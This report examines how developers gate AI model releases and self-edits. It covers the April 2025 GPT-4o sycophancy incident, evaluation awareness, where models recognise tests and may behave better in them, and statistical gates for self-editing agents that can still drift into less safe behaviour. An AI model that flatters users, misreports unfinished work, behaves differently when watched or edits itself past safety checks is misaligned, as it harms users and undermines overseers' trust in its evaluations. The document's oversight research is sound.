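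When a separate experiment increased the test data from 10% to 40% of the total, MARC-P shipped more routers, and the share of all cases in which it shipped a router that broke its contract fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. It also chose cheaper routers, and those savings can offset part of the cost of the extra test data.

These tests used stored benchmark answers rather than live requests, and the loss measured wrong answers, not dangerous actions. Rare harms would need smaller margins. The office team's limit of 5 violations per 10,000 tasks is 0.05%, so no version could score 5 percentage points below it.

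*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) describes a router that adjusts as it runs. User satisfaction must reach a set level with a stated probability, and a judge model rates each answer on six qualities, including safety. The router keeps a running record of past failures and adds a safety margin to its estimates. Versions without either feature were cheaper but almost never met the requirement.

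### What safeguards cost

Safeguards also use computing power and time, so a team's budget limits which ones it can run. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these increases made the system less practical to deploy.

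A stronger classifier that reads each answer together with the user's request cost about 50% more than the original classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this cost with a cascade. A small classifier checks every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. If the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one, the average cost is

1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43

of what it would cost to run the large classifier on everything. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the cost of the stronger classifier by a factor of 5.4.

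The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes. This made the whole system more than 40 times cheaper to run than the single strong classifier. The new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and did better than the earlier systems in Anthropic's tests against attackers.

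Probes may suit other companies too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining a probe with a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy and cost little more than using the probe alone.

OpenAI uses a model that reasons about the company's safety policies before judging content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* states that this reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers select the content that the reasoning model reviews. Using more computing power does not always improve protection. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning models OpenAI released.

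Using a cheaper main model can free up budget for a safeguard. Suppose the office team develops a checker that reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. It blocks half of all severe violations, lowers task success by 0.2 points, and adds 0.4 cents and up to one second to each task.

| Version with checker | Task success (%) | Severe violations per 10,000 tasks | Cents per task | Highest 95th-percentile latency (seconds) |
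|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.8 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Compressed | 77.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Distilled | 76.8 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Routed | 76.3 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The compressed version may be too slow with the checker, but the routed version is fast enough to include it. With the checker, the routed version meets even a limit of 1 violation per 10,000 tasks, which no version could previously do within 5 seconds.

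If the limit stays at 5, however, the rule picks the distilled model with the checker, because it passes every gate and costs only 1.3 cents. The team would have added a safeguard and ended up with 3 violations per 10,000 tasks, twice as many as the routed version without one. A rule that minimises cost will give up any safety beyond the limit if that saves money. If the team wants the checker to make its customers safer, it has to lower the limit when adding it.

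## What happens when the harm is not among the things measured?

All the rules so far compare candidates on metrics chosen in advance. A candidate that causes harm those metrics don't measure can pass every gate. In April 2025 OpenAI approved such a candidate, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, recent information and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,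 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose among many versions of the update. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI first picked a handful of versions that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, then tried them on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

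The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Employees told the Times that this team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI describes a weaker warning, saying that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off but that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing.

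None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good results on everything it measured and its testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users who tried it liked it.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

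The version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a candidate shares a fault with the current version, comparing the two can't reveal it and rolling back can't remove it.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. The timing alone also does not prove that the chatbot caused a crisis.

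### A training failure and a release failure

OpenAI made one mistake in training the model and another in approving it. A small example with fictional numbers illustrates the first. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from user approval, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.7. If user approval has weight w, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.7w

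Once w exceeds 2/3, the flattering answer earns a higher combined reward, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main reward is still 0.2 points higher for the honest answer. OpenAI called its explanation of the real case an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed.

The second mistake was in the release rule, which gave the testers' warning no fixed role, so good metrics could outweigh it. A better mix of rewards would have produced a better candidate, but the same rule could still have approved a later one with a different unmeasured harm. Engineers would still have had to retrain HH if a better release rule had been in place, though that rule would have stopped its release.

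### What OpenAI changed

Before April, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good
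- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- add tests for sycophancy and improve its offline and A/B tests
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave
- let volunteers try some candidates before launch
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April, but OpenAI had no test for it. The first promise is the most far-reaching because it lets a team stop a launch before anyone has built the right test.

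### Did later releases follow the new rule?

OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's safety tests, gives GPT-5's main chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

The card also warned that emotional dependence and distress were hard to measure. OpenAI had no release tests for them when it launched the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how that version scored on such tests, which the company wrote later. The table also includes results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). A score of 1 means no response broke OpenAI's policies.

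| Update | Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant | Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant | Emotional reliance in long simulated conversations | 0.952 | 0.992 |

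OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the models fail on them more often than in ordinary use. This choice of cases may also make the October version's improvement look larger than it was.

A worse test score did not necessarily block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports slight declines on emotional reliance for both new models and on mental health for one of them. OpenAI shipped both and kept measuring, because bad answers were too rare to count precisely in a small A/B test. It also shipped GPT-5.3 Instant despite lower scores on self-harm and sexual content, because online testing had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm and ChatGPT had separate safeguards against sexual content. The company again gave reassuring results from live use more weight than a warning, but this time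 it had measured the problem and published its reasons.

The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 don't mention the judgement of expert testers or give a score that would have blocked the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its main promise. The public might never learn of a successful veto, since companies rarely publish reports on models they never release. OpenAI did withhold a model in 2026 because of its behaviour, but internal tests had revealed that problem.

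The models seem to have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites two outside studies that found newer models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and people who say it harmed them or their relatives have filed at least 13 lawsuits.

A harmless incident suggests that rewards can still cause changes no test detects. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to favour metaphors about such creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality. Users and employees noticed it, but no evaluation had flagged it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when engineers found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins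 again when they tested the new model in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

### What a gate can do about unmeasured harm

A team can give expert testers a veto, release a candidate gradually, monitor it after release and keep a list of past failures to test for. These measures catch different problems.

An expert can veto a change before anyone has defined a metric for the harm. A tester might notice, for example, that the office agent describes unfinished tasks as nearly done. Neither task success nor severe violations would measure this behaviour, but the tester could still put the candidate on hold.

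A staged rollout limits how many people a bad candidate can harm, but someone still has to notice the harm. In April OpenAI tried HH on a small group first and found that the group liked it. Suppose the office agent causes an unexpected harm once in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the team needs 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance that it happens at least once. If customers report only one case in 20, the team needs 600,000 tasks for the same chance of receiving a report. At 10 million tasks a year, 600,000 tasks take about three weeks if the candidate gets all the traffic, or seven months if it gets a tenth.

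Monitoring for problems that customers don't report can shorten this delay. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to search past conversations for users who became more upset. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. Without asking for clarification or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. The method is less suited to detecting sycophancy, because a flattered user may become happier.

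Once a team has found a failure, it can test every later candidate for that failure. This prevents the same failure from returning unnoticed but offers little protection against new ones.

### Is an expert veto arbitrary?

Critics can say that an expert veto replaces a public rule with personal taste. Testers may disagree with each other, favour a style they helped create or block a colleague's project for bad reasons. They may also disagree with the customers, who preferred HH in April. Hindsight makes experts look more reliable than they are, because people remember the warning that proved right and forget the false alarms.

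Even good testers would raise many false alarms if harmful candidates are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidates have a serious unmeasured fault. Testers object to 80% of the faulty candidates and 20% of the others. They then raise

5 × 80% + 95 × 20% = 4 + 19 = 23 objections

Only 17% of these are right. If each objection led to rejection, the team would lose 19 good candidates to stop 4 bad ones.

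The best reply is to have an objection put the candidate on hold instead of rejecting it. If each investigation takes a week, the team spends 23 weeks on investigations per 100 candidates and has a chance to catch four serious faults. It can also require testers to describe the behaviour with examples, so that others can look for it. The team can then write a test or explain why it is overruling the objection. A record of objections would show over time which testers' warnings tend to be right.

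A veto can only block a candidate, so a biased tester can delay a good one but can't get a bad one past the other gates. Choosing metrics and thresholds takes judgement too, and the people who do it can be just as biased. But a tester who blocks candidates for personal reasons still does damage, so someone has to be able to overrule the veto, preferably not the manager responsible for the launch date.

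### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

For the April update, for example, OpenAI trained the model to earn users' approval and then treated their approval in the A/B test as a reason to launch it. The test result partly reflected how well the training had worked, so it was weak evidence that the model was good for users.

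Tests for sycophancy can also miss the harm they are meant to measure. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5. If the same grader also judges the finished model, a low score could mean that the model flatters people less or that it has learned to flatter them in ways the grader misses. A team needs other evidence, such as human ratings, to tell which is true. In its monitoring work, OpenAI deliberately did not make users' mood a training target.

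Developers can also wear out a test without training on its score. Suppose candidate A's 10 violations per 10,000 tasks come from 40 separate faults, each of which causes a violation in one of every 40,000 tasks. On a test of 20,000 tasks, each fault has a 39% chance of appearing, so the test reveals about 16 of them. Engineers repair those 16 and run the same test again. It now finds no violations, which would normally be strong evidence that the rate is below 1.5 per 10,000. But 24 faults remain, and the true rate is

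24 × 10,000 / 40,000 = 6 violations per 10,000 tasks

A fresh set of 20,000 tasks would reveal about 12 violations, and A would fail.

The engineers' mistake was to use the same tasks to find the agent's faults and to prove that it had none. They did nothing dishonest, and their repairs made the agent safer. But the team needs new tasks for the final decision, and these become less useful each time engineers learn which ones the agent failed. Trying many versions and keeping the best result adds another error, even if nobody studies the failures.

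### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Suppose candidate A recognises 80% of test tasks and commits no violations on those. Its measured rate would be 2 per 10,000 instead of 10, which is within the limit of 5.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about each of 746 records of tests and real conversations. Models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's earlier ones.

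The exact figures depend on the comparison material. Models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other models, whichever model was judging. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They also stress that they measured only whether a model can identify a test when asked. A model that can do this may not do it unprompted during ordinary work, or may not act on the result.

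Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. OpenAI states that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap measures how much a model's willingness to comply depends on whether it seems to be under observation. But one percentage point is 20 times the office team's limit, so a gap of less than one point could still hide a rare, severe harm.

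It is also hard to show that awareness caused a good result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed awareness of alignment testing in 14% of samples. The model deceived less often in those samples overall, but there was no consistent link within individual test settings. This can happen if some settings look more like tests and also offer fewer reasons to deceive. Apollo Research no longer considers the overall pattern clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest, but it can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in real use.

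*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. A release rule should treat such a case as missing evidence and hold the candidate rather than pass it.

More realistic tests can help. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now has the candidate write new answers in earlier conversations and checks them for undesirable behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 types of such behaviour before launch and compared them with what happened afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the candidate took these replays for tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays gave a better estimate than the previous model's rate in 8 of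 11 cases. They were also more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where a comparison was possible.

These numbers are small, and replays work only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sampled conversations. They also rely on graders for failures OpenAI already knows about. Replaying conversations in April 2025 would have produced many examples of flattery, but someone would still have had to read them or decide to count the flattery.

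## Can an automatic gate be trusted with changes an AI system proposes to itself?

Expert testers can spend days with a new model, but they can't keep up with an agent that proposes dozens of changes to itself in an afternoon. Developers of such agents usually let a program decide instead. The process is a loop:

1. The agent, or another model, proposes an edit to the agent's prompts, skills or code, often after studying recent failures.
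2. An automatic gate tests the edited version on a set of validation tasks and accepts or rejects it.
3. An accepted edit becomes part of the incumbent, and the next proposal builds on it.

When an AI system proposes changes to itself, the weights of its underlying language model usually stay the same. The Self-Improving Coding Agent is one such system, and its score combined success, cost and time. The simplest gate, which researchers call greedy, accepts every edit that raises the average score on the validation tasks.

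### Why a higher average is not enough

An agent's average score can rise while it loses abilities. Suppose the office agent solves 76 of 100 validation tasks. An edit lets it solve 12 more but makes it fail 8 that it used to solve, so its score rises to 80. A greedy gate accepts the edit, and the 8 failures stay in every later version unless another edit happens to fix them.

The score can also rise by luck, and trying many edits makes this likely. Suppose the agent proposes 20 edits that have no effect, and the gate tests each one on its own random sample of 100 tasks. Every version has a true success rate of 76%, but the standard error of each result is 4.3 points. On average, the best of the 20 scores about 84%. A team that believed this figure would expect an 8-point gain and get none. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

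*PACE* (2026) reports how often a greedy gate makes this mistake with small language models. The gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on average, and a check that removed the randomness from the models' answers found that 72% to 100% of these were not real improvements. Gates that required statistical evidence accepted fewer than one edit per run. The greedy gate's edits lowered accuracy on new tasks by 4.9 points for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. They did no net damage to a model with 3 billion parameters, although none of the edits accepted for that model was a real improvement.

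### SAGE: comparing versions task by task

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, replace the average with a comparison on each task. Their agent keeps its instructions in a skill document, and an existing program called SkillOpt proposes edits to it. The gate runs the old and new documents on the same validation tasks. It counts w wins, which only the new version solves, and ℓ losses, which only the old version solves. It accepts an edit under three conditions:

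1. The weighted gain, w − λℓ, is above zero. Here λ is at least 1, so a loss counts for at least as much as a win.
2. A one-sided test shows that the wins are unlikely to be luck.
3. The losses are at most a set share of the tasks the old version solved.

For the test, the gate assumes that the edit only breaks even, which means that each win or loss is a win with probability λ/(1 + λ). It then calculates

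p = probability of at least w wins among w + ℓ tasks

and requires p to be below a chosen level, such as 5%. The formula printed in the paper counts only results with more than w wins. That must be a slip, because it would let an edit pass with a single win and no losses.

With λ = 1, the edit with 12 wins and 8 losses has p = 25%, so SAGE rejects it. An edit with eight wins and no losses has p = 0.4%. With λ = 2, the edit with 12 wins and 8 losses fails the first condition, since 12 − 16 is negative. To pass at the 5% level, an edit with no losses needs five wins if λ = 1 and eight if λ = 2.

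Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on five benchmarks with four language models. SkillOpt proposed the edits in every case, and both gates had the same budget. These are the results for the model DeepSeek-V4, where the regression rate is the share of previously solved tasks that accepted edits broke:

| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, task-by-task comparison without the test | Final score, SAGE |
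|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (LiveMath) | 36.5% | 0% | 34.2 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | 16.6% | 0% | 47.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Questions with search results (SearchQA) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.7 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| Questions about business documents (OfficeQA) | 42.8% | 0% | 32.9 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.6 | 69.9 | 72.9 |

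SAGE had a higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.7 points, and a lower regression rate in 19 of them. The task-by-task comparison accounted for 6.2 of those points and the statistical test for the other 2.5.

The tables omit the unedited document's score. A gate that rejected every edit would have a regression rate of zero and keep that score, so some of SAGE's advantage may come from blocking bad edits rather than finding good ones. The scores also have no error bars.

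SAGE's test limits the risk of error for a single edit, but the overall risk grows as more edits are tested. Over 30 independent tests of useless edits at the 5% level, the chance of accepting at least one is 79%. Wang and colleagues also point out that the gate reuses the same validation tasks, which their guarantee does not cover.

### TRUST: limiting mistakes over many rounds

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) present a gate, TRUST, that limits the false evolution rate across the whole series of updates. This rate is the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a stated margin. In their main experiments, the margin is 10 percentage points and the limit is 30%.

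The gate tests each update by running the old and new versions on randomly chosen validation tasks. The evidence for the update starts at 1, and after each task the gate multiplies it by a number that depends on which version did better. The gate accepts the update as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate allowed in that round. If the update truly loses 10 points or more, the evidence does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

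Suppose α is 1%, so the evidence must reach 100. With bets of moderate size, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. Ten wins in a row or 86 ties in a row would be enough. An edit that changes nothing can therefore pass, since TRUST is a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the new version is much worse.

The value of α changes from round to round. Dividing the 30% limit equally over 30 rounds gives 1% for the first. The gate multiplies this 1% by one more than the number of updates it has already accepted, up to a cap, so after four acceptances α is 5%. It can rise because a longer list of accepted updates can contain more mistakes without the share of mistakes going up. A language model also reads the history and gives promising updates more of the allowance. Its judgement can be wrong without breaking the guarantee, because whatever it uses on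 one update is unavailable for later ones.

TRUST requires more evidence from tasks it has used before, since the agent may have learned from the earlier results. In one setting, 23% of accepted updates were not improvements when the researchers switched this correction off, and the share fell to zero when they set it to three times its usual size. The guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size from data.

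They compared five gates on multi-step reasoning, reading comprehension and programming. Each gate ran for 30 rounds, five times on each benchmark with each of two models. The validation set had 200 examples, and 300 others served only as a final test. The table averages the results over the six combinations of benchmark and model. SGM-B and SGM-H limit the chance of even one mistake over all rounds, while PACE's gate limits the chance of a mistake in each round.

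| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Accepted updates that did not improve the agent | Improving updates accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| SGM-B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| SGM-H | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST reduced the share of accepted updates that were not improvements from 45.59% to 2.78%, and all of the remaining ones came from two of its 30 runs. PACE's share was even lower, but it accepted fewer good updates and ended with a slightly lower score than TRUST. The greedy gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST and beat it in two of the six combinations, so TRUST's clearest benefit is that the agent rarely got worse as it was updated.

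The proven limit is much weaker than these results. It would allow 30% of accepted updates to cause a loss of 10 points or more, and it would not count a 9-point loss as a mistake. A long series of such losses is the same drift that non-inferiority margins caused for medical software.

### An error budget for an endless series of edits

An agent that goes on editing itself indefinitely has no last round, so its developers can't divide an error budget equally. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, solves this with a budget that shrinks for ever. If the total is δ, the k-th test gets

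δₖ = δ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

These amounts add up to δ over an endless series of tests, so any finite number of tests uses less than δ. If δ is 5%, the first test may use 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the hundredth 0.0007%. Under a simple coin-flip test, an edit with no losses would need 6 wins to pass the first test, 12 to pass the tenth and 18 to pass the hundredth.

The gate runs the incumbent and the edited version on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement. The limit is "anytime-valid", so the gate can check it after every result without raising the risk of error. The gate then subtracts an allowance for how the edit may change the tasks and data the agent encounters. If the remainder is above a small negative tolerance, the gate accepts the edit. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent and returns "no solution found", as a Seldonian algorithm does. Each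 round also produces a certificate that records the decision and the error budget it used, which people can audit.

Sengupta acknowledges that this gate may reject edits indefinitely. In the one experiment that used it, on 52 programming problems, it rejected every edit. The agent solved 36 problems in that run and 29 in a control run without the gate. Both runs used the same configuration, so the difference was due to chance.

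That difference makes the paper's main result hard to interpret. The full system solved 34 problems, 5 more than the control, and Sengupta credits its algorithms with the gain. A second model gained 4. Each figure comes from a single run, and both gains are smaller than the difference that chance alone produced. The full system also left this gate out, because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for all the other scheduled parts.

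The gate's mathematical guarantees are also unproven for agents that edit themselves. The published theorems assume that the tasks and tests come from outside the agent, but a self-editing agent influences both. Sengupta calls it an open conjecture that the guarantees still hold in this case.

### Planning when to update

A team can also limit harmful updates by choosing in advance when to make them. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, study models that engineers retrain as new data arrive. The schedule is fixed before anyone has seen the new versions, a situation they compare to the FDA's change control plans. If Vₜ is the true value of the version in use in period t, the problem is

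maximise E[(V₁ + V₂ + … + V_T) / T]

subject to E[number of harmful updates] ≤ ε

where E means the expected value and an update is harmful if the new version is worse than the one it replaces.

Each possible schedule is a path through the versions. The path 1 → 3, for example, keeps version 1 for two periods and then uses version 3 until the end. Each step has a reward, which is the expected value of the version in use multiplied by the share of time it is in use. Each step also has a probability that the next version will be worse. The sum of these probabilities along a path is the expected number of harmful updates, even if the updates are not independent.

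Suppose the office team will train four versions with expected task success of 70%, 74%, 77% and 79%. The risk of a harmful update is 20% from version 1 to 2 but only 8% from version 1 to 3, because a larger expected improvement is less likely to be a loss in disguise. With invented risks for the other steps, the possible schedules are:

| Schedule | Average task success (%) | Expected harmful updates |
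|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 → 4 | 72.3 | 0.04 |
| 1 → 2 | 73 | 0.20 |
| 1 → 3 | 73.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 → 3 → 4 | 74 | 0.38 |
| 1 → 2 → 4 | 74.3 | 0.32 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 74.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | 75 | 0.75 |

With a budget of 0.1, the team should skip version 2 and wait for version 3. With a budget of 0.35, it should use versions 2 and 4 and skip version 3. A larger budget can therefore change when the team updates as well as how often.

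Real schedules have too many paths to list. Zhou and colleagues estimate the rewards and costs from past training runs and then use dynamic programming, which builds long paths out of the best short ones. If F(j, b) is the highest reward for reaching version j with a budget of b, then

F(j, b) = the largest value, over all earlier versions i, of F(i, b − cost of i → j) + reward of i → j

They also calculate how long a team should wait between updates. Suppose the model improves by μ per period on average, with random variation σ. Over a long schedule, the best wait is roughly

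(2σ²/μ²) × ln(T/ε)

Doubling the noise therefore makes the wait four times as long. Over 100 periods, reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 9.2, so a budget 100 times stricter only about doubles the wait.

In a simulation with clear improvements and a budget of 0.01, the method achieved 82% of the gain from updating every period, compared with 53% for the best evenly spaced schedule. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with data from a large trial of stroke treatments.

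The method suits regular retraining better than an agent that edits itself. It assumes that later versions are better on average and that putting a version into use doesn't affect the next ones. A self-editing agent builds each proposal on the last accepted edit, so the second assumption fails. All harmful updates also count equally against the budget, so a drop of 0.1 points uses as much of it as a collapse.

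### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no fully automatic gate can be right about every possible update. They treat agents as computer programs and make three main assumptions:

- The gate is a program that always finishes and answers yes or no.
- The true quality of an agent depends on what it does, and no limit applies to how long it may run.
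- A proposed agent may contain any code, including a copy of the gate.

A perfect gate would never accept an update that is not an improvement and never reject one that is. To show that it can't exist, Moser and colleagues use a very simple measure of quality. An agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent scores 0. The new candidate runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

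- If the gate accepts it, the candidate outputs 0. It is no better than the incumbent, so the gate has accepted a useless update.
- If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1. It is better than the incumbent, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. A gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals faces the same problem. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help either. If a gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every update, a program could work through all the gate's possible coin tosses and take the majority answer, which would be a perfect gate again. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

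Developers can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the two demands. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and TRUST did well in its experiments while rejecting most improvements. The theorem does not establish how often an ordinary agent would propose such a candidate, and it does not apply to gates that consult a person.

Time limits also remove the contradiction. If the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and gives each a fixed time to answer, it can run them all and find an improvement whenever there is one within the time limit. The trick with the copied gate no longer works, because the gate takes longer to run than any proposal is allowed.

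But the tested score can then rise while true quality falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each one makes the agent faster on one task and wrong on another. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Correct within the time limit (tested score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
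| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The measurements here are exact, so better statistics would not reveal the problem. SAGE's comparison would not reveal it either, because the tasks the agent now gets wrong had already counted as failures for being too slow. An office agent could drift in the same way if waiting for a customer to confirm a deletion took it past the time limit, because edits that made it skip the confirmation would score higher. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit.

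### Gates with a separate safety requirement

SAGE, TRUST, Sengupta's gate and the planning method all evaluate an update by a single measure of performance. Gao and colleagues suggest that future gates could maximise performance while keeping safety metrics within set ranges.

Self-editing can make an AI system less safe even when nobody intends it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household. The agents stored and reused experience from harmless tasks only, but attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models can also become less safe after training on their own output, even when it contains nothing explicitly harmful.

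Some newer gates protect more than one measure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses non-inferiority tests on several protected capabilities, but warns that they can't cover every kind of failure. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires a gain and limits how much the agent may lose on a set of retained tasks. According to *Masked Erosion* (2026), a system called SHE accepts edits to an agent's safety measures only if safety improves and usefulness does not fall.

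*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) shows how much a second requirement can matter. An agent proposed edits to fix particular failures, and the gate also checked whether they harmed protected behaviour. Of 383 edits that the gate rejected after replaying test cases, 211 had improved the failure they targeted but damaged protected behaviour. A gate that checked only the targeted failure would have accepted all 211. The experiment's gate checked at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed other damage. Performance still declined as accepted edits accumulated, even though each had passed on its own.

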